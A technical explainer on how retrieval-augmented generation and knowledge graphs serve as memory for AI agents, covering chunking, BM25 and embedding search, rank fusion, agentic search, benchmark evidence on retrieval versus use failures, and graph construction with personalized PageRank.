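# Retrieval and knowledge graphs as memory for AI agents: where retrieved text helps and where agents do not act on it

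## How an AI agent is given information it was not trained on

Retrieval and knowledge graphs give an AI agent information that its language model did not learn in training. Both keep the information in a store outside the model, and a program selects items from the store and adds them to the model's input. Developers use them to help an agent answer questions about private or recent matters and to make it follow rules that users set in earlier sessions. They work far more reliably for answering questions than for making the agent follow rules.

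### Models, context and agents

A language model is a program that takes in text and continues it one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Its output depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explains in its teaching material that the ability to recite facts emerged as a side effect of learning to predict text. A model's trained knowledge is what it can recall from its weights alone, which does not include last week's meeting or a company's unpublished code.

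Information a model was not trained on has to reach it through its context. Anthropic defines the context window as all the text a model can reference while generating a response, including the response itself, and compares it to working memory. The window has a fixed size, for example 200,000 or 1 million tokens for the models in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

An agent is a language model run in a loop with tools. On each turn the model produces an answer or an action, such as a search or an edit to a file. Ordinary software carries out the action and adds the result to the context, and the loop repeats until the task ends. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, a survey of the field, write one step of this loop as

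aₜ = π(oₜ, mₜ, Q), with mₜ = R(Mₜ, oₜ, Q).

Here aₜ is the action at step t, π is the agent's way of choosing actions, oₜ is what the agent observes and Q is the task. Mₜ is everything in the memory at step t, and R is the search that selects mₜ, the part of Mₜ that the model receives. After acting, the agent may add new material to the memory, merge duplicates or discard material that is no longer useful. Searching and updating the memory are both optional. Some systems search only once, at the start of a task, and leave mₜ empty after that.

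The formula also explains why agents forget. The weights normally stay fixed while an agent works, and each new session starts with an empty context, so the agent keeps nothing from earlier sessions unless M carries it over. *Decision Context* (Vahdat and Vaezipoor, 2026) describes a security analyst who repeatedly corrects an agent, telling it to check the access policies before the network configuration and to keep requesting pages until the results run out. The agent improves during the session because the corrections accumulate in its context, but the next day the analyst has to repeat them all.

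### Three places where information can sit

Developers can add new information to the model's weights, include all of it in the prompt, or keep it in an external store to search when needed. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) describes the drawbacks of each option.

Fine-tuning trains the model further, storing new information in its weights alongside what it learned before. The model can then use the information without searching for it, and may apply it beyond the training examples. But each update requires training data and computation, and once a fact is spread across the weights, it is hard to date, trace to a source or delete. Repeated updates can also damage older abilities, which is called catastrophic forgetting.

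Text in the prompt takes effect immediately and keeps its exact wording. But it uses part of the context window in every session, and a model's performance can drop sharply as the context grows, even well below the window's limit. With context files, for example, a developer writes project instructions in a file called CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, and the coding agent loads the file into the prompt when a session begins.

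An outside store persists between sessions and can grow without changing the model. People can read a single record, correct it or keep its older versions. The store may hold chunks, which are passages of text saved and retrieved as units, or a knowledge graph, in which named relations connect entities. The weakness of any store is that a saved record may never reach the model because other records rank above it in the search, which *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* calls "functional forgetting".

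Retrieved text also ends up in the context, so a store differs from a long prompt in where the information is kept between uses and what selects it. Real products mix the two. Claude Code keeps notes that the model writes for itself, and loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of an index file (whichever limit comes first) at the start of every conversation. The model opens the detailed notes listed in the index only when a task requires them.

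*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) gave the combination of a store, a search and a language model its usual name, retrieval-augmented generation or RAG. Its system joined BART-large, a language model with 400 million weights, to an index of Wikipedia cut into 21 million passages of 100 words each. For a question x, a retriever gave each passage z a probability p(z|x), and the model gave each possible answer y a probability p(y|x,z). The system scored each answer by summing p(z|x) × p(y|x,z) over the top few passages. Training jointly adjusted the model and the part of the retriever that encodes questions, without labels showing which passage was the right one. To test whether changing the index would update the system's knowledge, Lewis and colleagues listed 82 world leaders whose posts had changed hands between December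 2016 and December 2018, and asked who held each post. Without retraining between runs, the system correctly named 70% of the 2016 leaders and 68% of the 2018 leaders when it used the index from the matching year, but only 12% and 4% when it used the other year's index.

Early RAG systems searched a fixed collection of text written by other people, whereas an agent's memory accumulates the agent's own history, including what users told it, what it tried and which commands failed. Hu and colleagues use this difference to distinguish RAG from agent memory, but acknowledge that the distinction has blurred because the two kinds of system share most of their techniques and some systems count as both.

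### Facts and rules

The same sentence in an agent's memory can serve as a fact that answers a question or as a rule that should change the agent's behaviour. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RAG in a Trenchcoat*, construct a case in which a user talks with an agent over ten sessions. In the third, while reviewing an incident, the user remarks that every public-facing endpoint should have rate limiting. (An endpoint is an address at which a program accepts requests, and rate limiting caps how many it accepts in a given time.) If the user later asks which rate-limiting setup the team has, the remark serves as a fact, and the question contains the words a search needs to find it. If the user instead asks for a new endpoint that sends password-reset emails, without mentioning rate limiting, the remark serves as a rule, and remembering it helps only if the new code limits requests.

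The second case is harder, partly because the request for an endpoint does not show that the model lacks information. The model cannot answer a question about the team's setup from trained knowledge, but it can write endpoint code that runs and still breaks the rule. The rule is also harder to find by search, because it may have little similarity in meaning to the request. Vahdat and Vaezipoor give the example of a user who wants the USD symbol next to amounts of money, an instruction with no similarity in meaning to a later request about a company called Beta Inc. Rules also come with conditions, such as "for enterprise clients", so the model has to judge whether a rule applies as well as what it requires. If it applies a rule where it does not belong, it can introduce errors that it would not have made without memory.

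Recalling stored history and following stored rules need different measurements. A recall benchmark scores an agent's answers to questions about the stored history. Rule-following is measured by the compliance rate, the share of applicable cases in which the agent follows the rule. A memory can do well on recall and badly on compliance.

### Advisory text and enforced checks

A rule in the context is advisory, so the model may not follow it. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes context files as "context, not enforced configuration" and does not guarantee strict compliance, especially when instructions are vague or contradict each other.

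An enforced check is a program outside the model that blocks, corrects or reports a breach of a rule. Claude Code supports such programs through hooks, which are commands it runs at fixed points in a session, whatever the model produces. Anthropic recommends hooks for actions that must always happen. For example, the line "run the tests before committing" in a context file is advisory text, but a hook can enforce the same rule by running the tests before each commit and stopping the commit if they fail.

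Checks of this kind need a condition that a program can test, such as whether the code calls a banned function. A program can't easily test whether code is readable. Claude Code also accepts hooks in which a model evaluates the condition. These can cover more rules, but the result again depends on a model's judgement.

### The chain from storage to use

For a stored item to affect what an agent does, four things have to happen. The system must store the item, the search must retrieve it, the program must show it to the model, and the model must use it. Most systems show the model whatever they retrieve, so three factors are enough to express the chance of success:

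P(success) = P(stored) × P(retrieved given stored) × P(used given retrieved).

The last factor includes the effect of how the program displays the item, for instance at the top of the context or in the middle of a long summary. Each factor is conditional on the step before it, so the formula does not require the steps to be independent.

The figures in this table are invented, to show how the arithmetic behaves.

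| Case (invented figures) | Stored | Retrieved given stored | Used given retrieved | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Perfect search | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Perfect storage and search | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Original search, better use | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.77 |

Perfect search raises success from 0.43 to 0.48. Adding perfect storage raises it only to 0.50, because the product cannot exceed its smallest factor. Raising the last factor to 0.90 increases success far more, without any change to the search.

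Improving one factor can also weaken another. Storing more, for example, makes it more likely that the right record exists but can make that record harder to find. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* describes a similar chain of four gates (preservation, access, utilization and effect) and proposes a "weakest-gate hypothesis": the least reliable gate limits the result, and improving an earlier one may not help. The three-factor formula leaves out the fourth gate, effect, which matters because an agent may use an item and do worse if the item is out of date or does not fit the case.

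An agent may also do the right thing without its memory. On Vahdat and Vaezipoor's benchmark of 71 scenarios, an agent with no memory reached an average compliance of 10%. A raw compliance rate therefore includes cases where the model would have complied anyway, so a fair test also runs the same tasks without the memory and compares the two rates.

*Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) estimates the factors separately by running an agent three times: once as it is, once with perfect search over the agent's own store, and once with both storage and search perfect. In the third run, the agent always has the needed information in view, next to competing items, so any remaining errors are failures of use. On the invented figures above, the three runs would score 0.43, 0.48 and 0.50. The agent would therefore lose about 5 points to search, 2.5 to storage and 50 to use. Storage fails in 5% of cases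 here but lowers the score by only 2.5 points, because half of those cases would have failed at use anyway.

Memory systems differ in where they lose information. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) compares a memory of written notes with plain RAG. Retrieval accounted for 81% of the shortfall from perfect accuracy with RAG, but only 6% with notes. Most of the loss with notes occurred while the model was writing them.

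For questions of fact, a model usually uses the information that reaches it. *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (Yuan, Su and Yao, 2026) tested one model, GPT-5-mini, on 1,540 questions about long conversations, using nine combinations of storage and search methods. Depending on the combination, the needed information failed to reach the model in 11% to 46% of questions, while the model failed to use information that did reach it in only 4% to 8%. Accuracy ranged from 49% to 81%, but with retrieval failures excluded, the model answered roughly 92% of questions correctly in both the worst and best combinations. Averaged over the three storage methods, accuracy was 57% with the weakest search method and 77% with the strongest.

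When an agent has to do more with a memory than repeat it, a larger share of its errors comes from failing to use retrieved information properly. *Mem2ActBench* (2026) tests whether agents can fill in a tool's settings from stored information. With stronger memory systems, a larger share of the failures involved items that the system had retrieved but the model did not use, although missed retrievals remained the largest group. In *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), whose tasks include weighing a memory against conflicting evidence, 61% to 62% of the errors of three memory systems came after the right memory had been retrieved. Use can be even less reliable when the memory is a rule. In one test, Liu and colleagues' own memory program retrieved the passage with the rule in all 20 scenarios, but the model applied the rule in only 35% of them. Better search could not have raised that figure, because retrieval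 had succeeded every time.

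## Finding relevant text: how retrieval works and what it misses

When an agent gives a wrong answer about something in its store, it is usually because the search did not return the right text. Most systems cut the stored documents into chunks, score each chunk against the query, and add the highest-scoring few to the prompt.

### Cutting documents into chunks

Systems search chunks because a whole document may be too long for the prompt, and because a single score for the document may not reflect the one paragraph that matters. Chunk sizes vary widely. Lewis and colleagues used passages of 100 words. BRIDGE, a memory program by Liu and colleagues, adds conversation to a block until the session ends or the block reaches 2,000 tokens.

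*NaviRAG* (Dai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that longer chunks keep more of the surrounding context but add irrelevant text and match a specific query less precisely. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues, 2026) compared two chunk sizes on 609 news articles and 2,255 questions. For 38% of the questions, the top 50 single-sentence chunks contained every fact needed. With sliding windows of 256 tokens, the figure was 57%. Part of that gain comes from returning more text, since 50 windows hold far more than 50 sentences.

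### Scoring by meaning

An embedding model turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers with a fixed length, such as 768 for the small model DistilBERT or 2,560 for Qwen3-Embedding-4B. Training adjusts the model so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The system embeds all the chunks in advance and stores the vectors in an index. When a query arrives, it embeds only the query and compares that vector q with each chunk's vector c by cosine similarity:

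cos(q, c) = (q · c) / (‖q‖ × ‖c‖).

The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors position by position and adds up the products. The bottom divides by the vectors' lengths, so the result depends only on their directions and lies between −1 and 1. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. For (3, 4) and (4, −3), which are at right angles, it is 0.

### Scoring by words

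BM25 is an older method that scores a chunk by the query words it contains. In its common form, the score is a sum over the words t in the query:

BM25(q, c) = Σ IDF(t) × f × (k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁ × (1 − b + b × |c| / L)).

Here f is the number of times t occurs in the chunk, |c| is the chunk's length and L is the average chunk length. IDF(t), the inverse document frequency, gives rare words more weight. If n of the N chunks in the store contain t, it equals ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)). In a store of 10,000 chunks, a word found in 10 chunks has a weight of about 6.9, and a word found in half of them has a weight of about 0.7.

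The constant k₁ limits the effect of repetition. BRIDGE sets it to 1.5, so in a chunk of average length, one occurrence multiplies the word's weight by 1, two occurrences by 1.43 and ten by only 2.17. The constant b corrects for length, because a long chunk is more likely to contain a given word by chance. With b at 0.75, one occurrence in a chunk of twice the average length multiplies the word's weight by 0.69.

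BM25 works well for names, error codes and exact phrases, but it fails when the query and the chunk use different words. In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) measured this on 46 short texts listing things people like, with queries of the form "who likes X". After they replaced the items in the texts with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score fell by more than 89%, while a Qwen3 embedding model's score fell by 38.9%.

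### Combining the two lists

Many systems run both searches and merge the results. Adding the raw scores would not work well, because cosine similarity never exceeds 1 and BM25 has no fixed maximum. Reciprocal rank fusion uses only a chunk's position in each list:

score(c) = 1 / (60 + rank by cosine) + 1 / (60 + rank by BM25).

A chunk missing from a list scores zero for that list. The table shows four cases in which each search returns its top 60 chunks, as in BRIDGE.

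| Chunk | Rank by cosine | Rank by BM25 | Fused score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 40 | 1/61 + 1/100 = 0.0264 |
| B | 5 | 6 | 1/65 + 1/66 = 0.0305 |
| C | missing | 1 | 1/61 = 0.0164 |
| D | 60 | 60 | 1/120 + 1/120 = 0.0167 |

Chunk B beats chunk A because both searches rank it fairly high. The formula gives so much weight to appearing in both lists that chunk D, last in both, also beats chunk C, which is first in one list and missing from the other. This can push an exact match down the merged list. If a user asks about an error code, BM25 may rank the only chunk containing that code first, but the chunk loses its place if its embedding is not similar to the query's.

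Relying on one search method is risky. Liu and colleagues found that accuracy on one benchmark's questions about updated memories differed by about 38 points between BM25 alone and cosine similarity alone.

### Reranking and insertion into the prompt

A reranker is a model that reads the query and a chunk together. An embedding model encodes each chunk before any query exists, so it cannot adapt the encoding to what a user asks. Reranking is slower, so systems apply it only to the best few dozen results. In *Is Agentic RAG worth it?*, Ferrazzi, Cvjeticanin and colleagues (2026) reranked the top 20 documents for questions about finance and English grammar. They measured NDCG@10, a score out of 100 that rises when relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results. Reranking raised the average score from 45.5 to 48.0. The average reached 49.5 when a model also replaced each query,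 before the search, with a short made-up answer, which tends to resemble the stored text more than a question does. Reranking only reorders the search results, so it cannot recover a chunk that the search missed.

The program then places the chosen chunks in the prompt, usually in order of relevance. BRIDGE instead sorts its ten chosen blocks by date. It shows three in full and the other seven as notes that a model wrote when storing them. Without sorting by date, accuracy on questions about facts that had changed fell by 7.7 points. When no blocks were shown in full, accuracy on questions about the assistant's own earlier statements fell by 30.2 points, because the notes lacked the details.

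### Why a search misses the right text

A chunk boundary can separate a fact from the words that identify it. Suppose one chunk ends with "The team chose Frankfurt for the payments service" and the next begins with "It moves there on 3 March". The second chunk contains the date but not the service or the city, so a query about when the payments service moves may not find it. Overlapping chunks help when the identifying words are close to the fact, but not when they appear only in the document's title.

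Banerjee and colleagues tested the effect of missing titles using questions about 281 research papers. Each question identified its paper only by an author's name or by two or three words from the title. When they embedded each paragraph alone, the top ten results contained all the evidence for 43.5% of the questions. Adding the paper's title to the start of each paragraph before embedding raised this to 61.0%. All five models tested gave better answers, and the only change in the text they read was which paragraphs were retrieved.

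Other questions need two documents, and only the first shows what to look for in the second. Banerjee and colleagues give the example "Which smart wearable was launched by a company based in Mumbai?" One stored line reports that Himalaya Inc. launched a wearable called FitBand, and another that Himalaya Inc. is based in Mumbai. The query does not contain the company's name, so retrieval has to pick out the line about its location from all the other lines about businesses in Mumbai. The questions about news articles each needed two to four facts from different articles. The top ten chunks contained at least one needed fact for 82% of these questions, but every needed fact for only 19%. For questions that required an inference across articles, they contained every needed fact only 8% of the time. Knowledge graphs, which store the link between company and city explicitly, are one response to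 this problem.

Near-duplicates cause a different kind of miss by crowding out other relevant text. The search scores each chunk separately, so copies of the same text get almost the same score. If eight of the ten places go to copies of one status report, only two remain for everything else. Agents are prone to this because they may record the same fact in every session. A program can remove near-duplicates before filling the prompt, but it may also remove a correction. For example, it might drop "The release server is now Boreas" because it is almost the same sentence as the outdated "The release server is Atlas".

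Neither cosine similarity nor BM25 takes account of dates, so an outdated version can rank above its replacement. If the search returns both versions with their dates, the model can choose the later one. If it returns only the old one, nothing in the context shows that the fact has changed. A growing store makes this harder. *With Argus Eyes*, a 2026 paper on blind spots in retrieval, cites evidence that compact embeddings return more false matches as the index grows and deteriorate faster than word-based methods.

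Finally, the needed text may have little in common with the query. In BRIGHT, a benchmark of questions from the StackExchange forums, a document counts as relevant if it helps answer the question, even if the two share few words. *AgenticRAG* (Suresh, Mak and colleagues, 2026) reports BRIGHT results on whole web pages. The top result alone captured 11.4% of the relevant pages with BM25 and 27.8% with the best embedding model. Standing rules, such as how to format amounts of money, can have even less in common with the requests they apply to.

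### What a single vector can and cannot represent

Some misses are mathematically unavoidable when each text has only one vector. Suppose a store holds n chunks and a search returns k of them. A set of k chunks is reachable if some query vector scores all of them above all the other chunks, by a margin of at least 2γ. Weller and colleagues proved that if every possible set of k chunks is reachable, the number of dimensions d (the numbers in each vector) must satisfy

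d ≥ ln C(n, k) / ln(1 + 1/γ),

where C(n, k) is the number of different sets of k chunks and all vectors have length 1.

The proof compares the query vectors for two different sets. Each set contains a chunk that the other lacks, so the two queries must rank these chunks in opposite orders. With the required margin, the query vectors must be at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around the query vectors therefore do not overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ. By volume, the larger ball has room for at most (1 + 1/γ)ᵈ of them. Each set needs its own ball, so the number of sets, C(n, k), cannot exceed this bound.

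With γ at 0.1 and a million chunks, the minimum is 12 dimensions for sets of two, 52 for sets of ten and 3,296 for sets of 1,000. Web-scale search mostly uses fewer than 1,000 dimensions, so it cannot return every possible large set. An agent that retrieves ten chunks from a store of 10,000 needs a minimum of only 33 dimensions.

In practice, more dimensions are needed than these minimums. Weller and colleagues adjusted the vectors directly to fit the right answers, without using any text or language model. Even then, 100 documents needed more than 18 dimensions for every pair to be retrievable, against a proved minimum of 4. They extrapolate that 1,024 dimensions could handle all pairs among about 4 million documents.

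They then built LIMIT, the full version of their "who likes X" test, with 50,000 texts and 1,000 queries, each with two correct texts. Leading embedding models struggled to place even 20% of the correct texts in their top 100 results, while BM25 scored almost perfectly. The theorem does not explain this failure, because vectors with 12 dimensions are enough for the 46 texts that contain all the correct answers, and the models had 1,024 or more. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (2026) also notes that the theory does not show that LIMIT needs large vectors.

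The hard part seems to be turning a query into the right vector. In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) kept the document vectors fixed on 20 datasets and calculated a vector for each query that would retrieve as many of the correct documents as possible. On nearly all the datasets, the calculated vectors found at least 95% of the correct documents. The vectors from embedding models rarely found more than 50%, and often less than 25%. The calculation uses the correct answers, so it shows that a good query vector exists, but not that a model can learn to produce it. Further training did not close the gap. On BRIGHT, a fine-tuned Qwen3-Embedding-4B found 98% of the correct documents for its training queries and 25% for new ones. Wikum and colleagues also constructed an artificial task that a small network could solve perfectly, but that a broad class of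 training methods could not learn in a practical number of steps.

Larger vectors alone are therefore unlikely to solve the problem. Multi-vector models, which keep a separate vector for each token and match query tokens to document tokens, do much better on LIMIT. After training, one found 99.8% of the correct texts for new queries, compared with 6.8% for the single-vector Qwen3 model. A language model can also find the correct texts by reading them. When Weller and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro all 46 texts and all 1,000 queries at once, it answered every query correctly.

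### Letting the agent search repeatedly

In one-shot retrieval, the program searches once, before the model starts to answer. In agentic search, the model writes the queries, reads the results and decides whether to search again. Agentic search suits questions that need linked documents. For example, once the model has read that Himalaya Inc. launched FitBand, it can search for Himalaya Inc.

Developers can prompt a model to search in this way or train it to. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes Search-R1, a 2025 system that uses reinforcement learning to teach a model when to search and what to search for. According to the guide, a version with 7 billion parameters answered general-knowledge questions more accurately than a model that retrieved text only once or a model that was prompted, but not trained, to search.

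Suresh and colleagues, at Microsoft, gave models tools to search a collection, find passages inside a document, open the document and summarise what they had read. On BRIGHT, the top result alone found 8.4% of the relevant pages with one-shot search and 49.6% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 controlled the tools. The one-shot figure comes from a company search engine built for speed and scale, so the best embedding model is a better baseline. It found 27.8%, almost 22 points less than the agent. The agent used about 52,000 tokens per question, 2.6 times as many as one-shot search. On questions about long financial reports, an agent running GPT-5-mini answered 92% correctly, using about 115,000 tokens per question. The same model answered 94% correctly when it was given the right page.

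Ferrazzi and colleagues reported less favourable results. Their agent wrote better queries than a fixed pipeline, with an average NDCG@10 of 55.6 against 52.8 across four datasets. But on two of the datasets, the agent scored 43.9 with repeated searching, while the fixed pipeline scored 49.5 with reranking. The agent searched again in only 10% of cases, and about half of the documents it then retrieved were ones it had already found. It could only search or answer, whereas Microsoft's agent could open documents and look for passages in them.

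How much a retrieval method helps also depends on the type of question. Dai and colleagues had a model work down from summaries to detailed passages. This improved answers to questions that drew on several parts of a long document, but made little difference when one passage held the answer. A search engine tuned for one-shot retrieval may also suit an agent poorly. *Agentic-R* (2026) found that such engines did not consistently beat general-purpose ones in agentic search, possibly because the tuned engines were trained on questions from people rather than queries written by agents.

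Agents can also search files directly, without embeddings. In *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 ordinary command-line tools such as grep, which lists the lines that match a pattern. On BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of difficult research questions, the agent answered 80.0% correctly at a total cost of $1,016, compared with 69.0% and $1,440 when the same model used an embedding search. Both agents could search repeatedly, so the difference comes from the tools. The command-line agent's advantage came more from locating and checking details within the documents it found than from finding more of the relevant documents.

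*Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, Kasturi and colleagues, 2026) compared grep with embedding search on 116 questions about long conversations. It tested ten combinations of a model and a harness, the software that runs the agent's loop. When the results went straight into the context, grep was more accurate in all ten, by between 1.7 and 23.3 points. When the results went into a file that the agent had to open, embedding search was more accurate in five. The extra step could lower accuracy sharply. With grep, GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex fell from 93.1% to 55.2%.

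These figures do not show that grep is better in general, and Sen and colleagues do not claim that it is. Many of the answers were exact dates, numbers or phrases, which suit word matching. The researchers' own harness also put 15 embedding results in the context at the start of each run, so its grep runs did not rely on grep alone. In a second experiment that included the same full conversations, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code scored 94.0% with grep, up from 76.7%, and embedding search now beat grep in the researchers' harness, by 92.2% to 89.7%. Because the results varied this much between experiments, small differences between the two methods mean little.

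Most tests of agentic search also differ from how agents use memory. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (2026), a survey, found that researchers evaluate these systems almost entirely on six sets of general-knowledge questions, where a sentence or two is enough evidence. Few researchers test them on private files or recent news. Repeated searching can also be slow. The survey reports that Adaptive-RAG, which chooses how many times to search, took an average of 0.35 seconds per question with no search, 3.08 seconds with one search and 27.18 seconds with several.

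### Missing evidence and unused evidence

In their October 2026 study, Banerjee and colleagues asked models to give the line numbers that supported each answer. They could then distinguish failures to find evidence from failures to use it by checking whether the evidence was in the context and whether the model had cited it.

The main comparison used 50 of the questions about news articles. In one condition, the model received the full articles that contained the evidence, mixed with 20 others, for a total of about 58,000 tokens. In the other, it received chunks that an embedding search chose from all 609 articles. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

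| | Full articles | Top 10 chunks | Top 200 chunks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86 | 60 | 76 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82 | 48 | 74 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78 | 44 | 66 |
| Questions with all the evidence in context | 100 | 28 | 90 |

With ten chunks, the models scored 26 to 34 points lower than with the full articles. With 200 chunks, the gap shrank to between 8 and 12 points, close to the 10% of questions that still lacked some evidence. This suggests that the search was the main source of wrong answers. But GPT-5 answered 60% of the questions correctly when only 28% had complete evidence, so some correct answers must have come from partial evidence, trained knowledge or guessing.

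The models were much worse at citing evidence than at answering. Even with the full articles, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash gave a correct answer and cited every necessary line for only 28% of the questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 8%. The claim in the study's title, that the problem is retrieval and not reading, fits the results for answers better than the results for citations.

The comparison also favours the full articles, because models given full articles were guaranteed to have the right ones. A second test, on research papers, was fairer because both conditions used the same 11 papers. The models either read all 11 in full or received three paragraphs that a search had chosen from them. All five models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, did better with the full papers on the 38 questions that had an answer. On a scale from 0 to 1, they scored between 0.05 and 0.13 higher than they did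 with the better of two ways of presenting the paragraphs.

When the search missed the evidence, the models often declined to answer. With the paragraphs in a plain list, they called 24% to 40% of the answerable questions unanswerable, compared with 13% to 18% when they had the full papers. This tendency helped on the 12 questions that had no answer, so the two methods looked about equal when averaged over all 50 questions.

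Fifty questions is a small sample, but three open-weight models showed the same pattern on 200 questions about the news articles. When they had to cite evidence, they scored 13 to 36 points higher with full articles than with ten chunks. Banerjee and colleagues used plain embedding search, without BM25, reranking or repeated searches, so a system with those additions might find more of the evidence.

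## Storing facts as a graph of entities and relations

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples, each made up of two entities and a named relation between them, such as (Himalaya Inc., is based in, Mumbai). The entities are the graph's nodes and the relations are its edges. If another document yields the triple (Himalaya Inc., launched, FitBand), the two facts share a node, and a program can get from Mumbai to FitBand in two steps. A model first has to rewrite all the text as triples, and its omissions and mistakes carry over into the graph.

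### From text to triples

*HippoRAG* (Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical way to build the graph. A language model is prompted twice for each passage, first to list the named entities and then, with that list in the prompt, to write triples without a fixed set of relation names. One passage, about a Portuguese footballer known as Alhandra, produced six triples, including (Alhandra, born in, Vila Franca de Xira). A second passage produced (Vila Franca de Xira, is a municipality in, Lisbon District). Answering the question "In which district was Alhandra born?" requires both passages, which the graph connects through the node for Vila Franca de Xira.

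The program must then handle entities that appear under several names. *Knowledge Graph Enhanced Memory-Augmented Retrieval for Long Context Modeling* (Alselwi, Suleiman and colleagues, 2026) merges two names into one node if their spelling similarity exceeds 0.85 or their embedding similarity exceeds 0.90. HippoRAG keeps both nodes and adds a synonym edge between them if their cosine similarity exceeds 0.8. For 11,656 passages from MuSiQue, a set of questions that each need several passages to answer, HippoRAG's graph had 91,729 nodes, 107,448 triples and 191,636 synonym edges.

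The program also records where each fact came from. HippoRAG keeps a table of how often each entity occurs in each passage. Zep, a commercial memory service for agents, links every fact to its source message or document, which Zep's *Context Graph overview* calls an episode. This link lets the program show the model the original wording and lets a person check the triple against it.

Each of these steps introduces errors. To measure extraction, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues compiled 239 correct triples from 20 passages and compared them with the output of several models. GPT-3.5 had a precision of 68% and a recall of 55%, so it missed almost half of the facts. *RAG vs. GraphRAG* (Han, Shomer and colleagues, 2025) used a later model, GPT-4o-mini, to build graphs for two sets of questions, and only about 66% of the entities that answered the questions appeared in the graphs.

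Extraction can also distort a fact. A passage about Vila Franca de Xira says that French followers of Afonso Henriques, Portugal's first king, reportedly founded the town around 1200. The model turned this into (Afonso Henriques, was Portugal's first king in, 1200), which attaches the town's founding date to the king's reign. Alselwi and colleagues' program looks for relations only between entities that are close together in the text, so it can miss a relation that spans two paragraphs.

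A program can merge two different entities or fail to merge two names for the same one. For example, the printer names XYZ-2000 and XYZ-3000 differ in one character out of eight. If the program calculates spelling similarity as one minus the number of edits divided by the length, they score 0.875. This is above the threshold of 0.85, so the program would merge the two printers and mix up their faults. A stricter threshold would prevent this but leave more nicknames and abbreviations as separate nodes, each with only some of the facts about the entity. A wrong synonym edge does less damage than a wrong merge because it keeps both nodes.

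Recording the source helps with these errors only if the program uses it. Han and colleagues tested a graph method on questions that need a single fact. They measured F1, a score out of 100 for the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. The method scored 34.3 when the model received only triples and 50.3 when it also received the text they came from.

### Following edges from a matched entity

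The simplest way to retrieve facts from a graph is to match the names in the question to nodes and collect the triples around them. LightRAG, a system from 2024, follows relations one step from each matched node, and other systems follow them several steps.

The number of triples reached grows quickly with each step. For the question about a wearable from a Mumbai company, the first step from Mumbai reaches every company in the city, and the second reaches every fact about those companies. If each node has 20 neighbours, two steps reach up to 400 nodes and three steps up to 8,000. A program therefore has to stop early or discard most of what it finds. Some systems ask a language model to choose an edge at each step. This makes the search more selective but adds a model call per step.

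Including all of an entity's neighbours can also displace better results. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues measured the share of needed passages that appeared among the top results, averaged over three question sets. Scoring passages only by the entities in the question put 50.7% of the needed passages in the top two results and 56.2% in the top five. Giving some weight to direct neighbours lowered the top-two share to 42.2% but raised the top-five share to 59.2%. HippoRAG's method reached 57.4% in the top two and 72.9% in the top five.

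### Spreading a score with personalized PageRank

HippoRAG uses personalized PageRank, a variant of the algorithm that Google first used to rank web pages. *Equivalence of Personalized PageRank and Successor Representations* (2025) describes it as a random walk that regularly restarts from chosen nodes. The score of a node is the long-run probability that the walk is there. HippoRAG restarts the walk from the entities in the question and repeats the following update until the scores settle:

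p ← αs + (1 − α)Wp.

Here p lists the nodes' scores, and these scores add up to 1. The starting distribution s divides 1 equally among the question's entities and gives every other node 0. W splits each node's score equally among its neighbours, and α is the restart probability, which HippoRAG sets to 0.5.

Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues use the example question "Which Stanford professor works on the neuroscience of Alzheimer's?" A graph with four nodes can show how the method finds the answer. Professor Thomas has one edge to Stanford and one to Alzheimer's, while another professor has an edge only to Stanford. The walk can follow edges in either direction.

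Stanford and Alzheimer's each start with a score of 0.5. In the first update, Stanford passes 0.25 to each professor and Alzheimer's passes 0.5 to Thomas. The formula halves these amounts, so Thomas gets 0.5 × (0.25 + 0.5) = 0.375 and the other professor gets 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125.

| Update | Stanford | Alzheimer's | Thomas | Other professor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
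| 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.406 | 0.344 | 0.188 | 0.063 |
| 3 | 0.328 | 0.297 | 0.273 | 0.102 |
| Final | 0.356 | 0.311 | 0.244 | 0.089 |

Thomas ends with 2.75 times the other professor's score because he receives score from both of the question's entities.

HippoRAG then scores each passage by adding the scores of the entities in it. A passage that places Thomas at Stanford gets 0.356 + 0.244 = 0.600, and one about his research on Alzheimer's gets 0.311 + 0.244 = 0.555. A passage that places the other professor at Stanford gets only 0.445. The method finds both passages about Thomas in a single search, although neither mentions both Stanford and Alzheimer's. An agent that searched repeatedly might have to go through many Stanford professors, or many Alzheimer's researchers, to find the one who is both.

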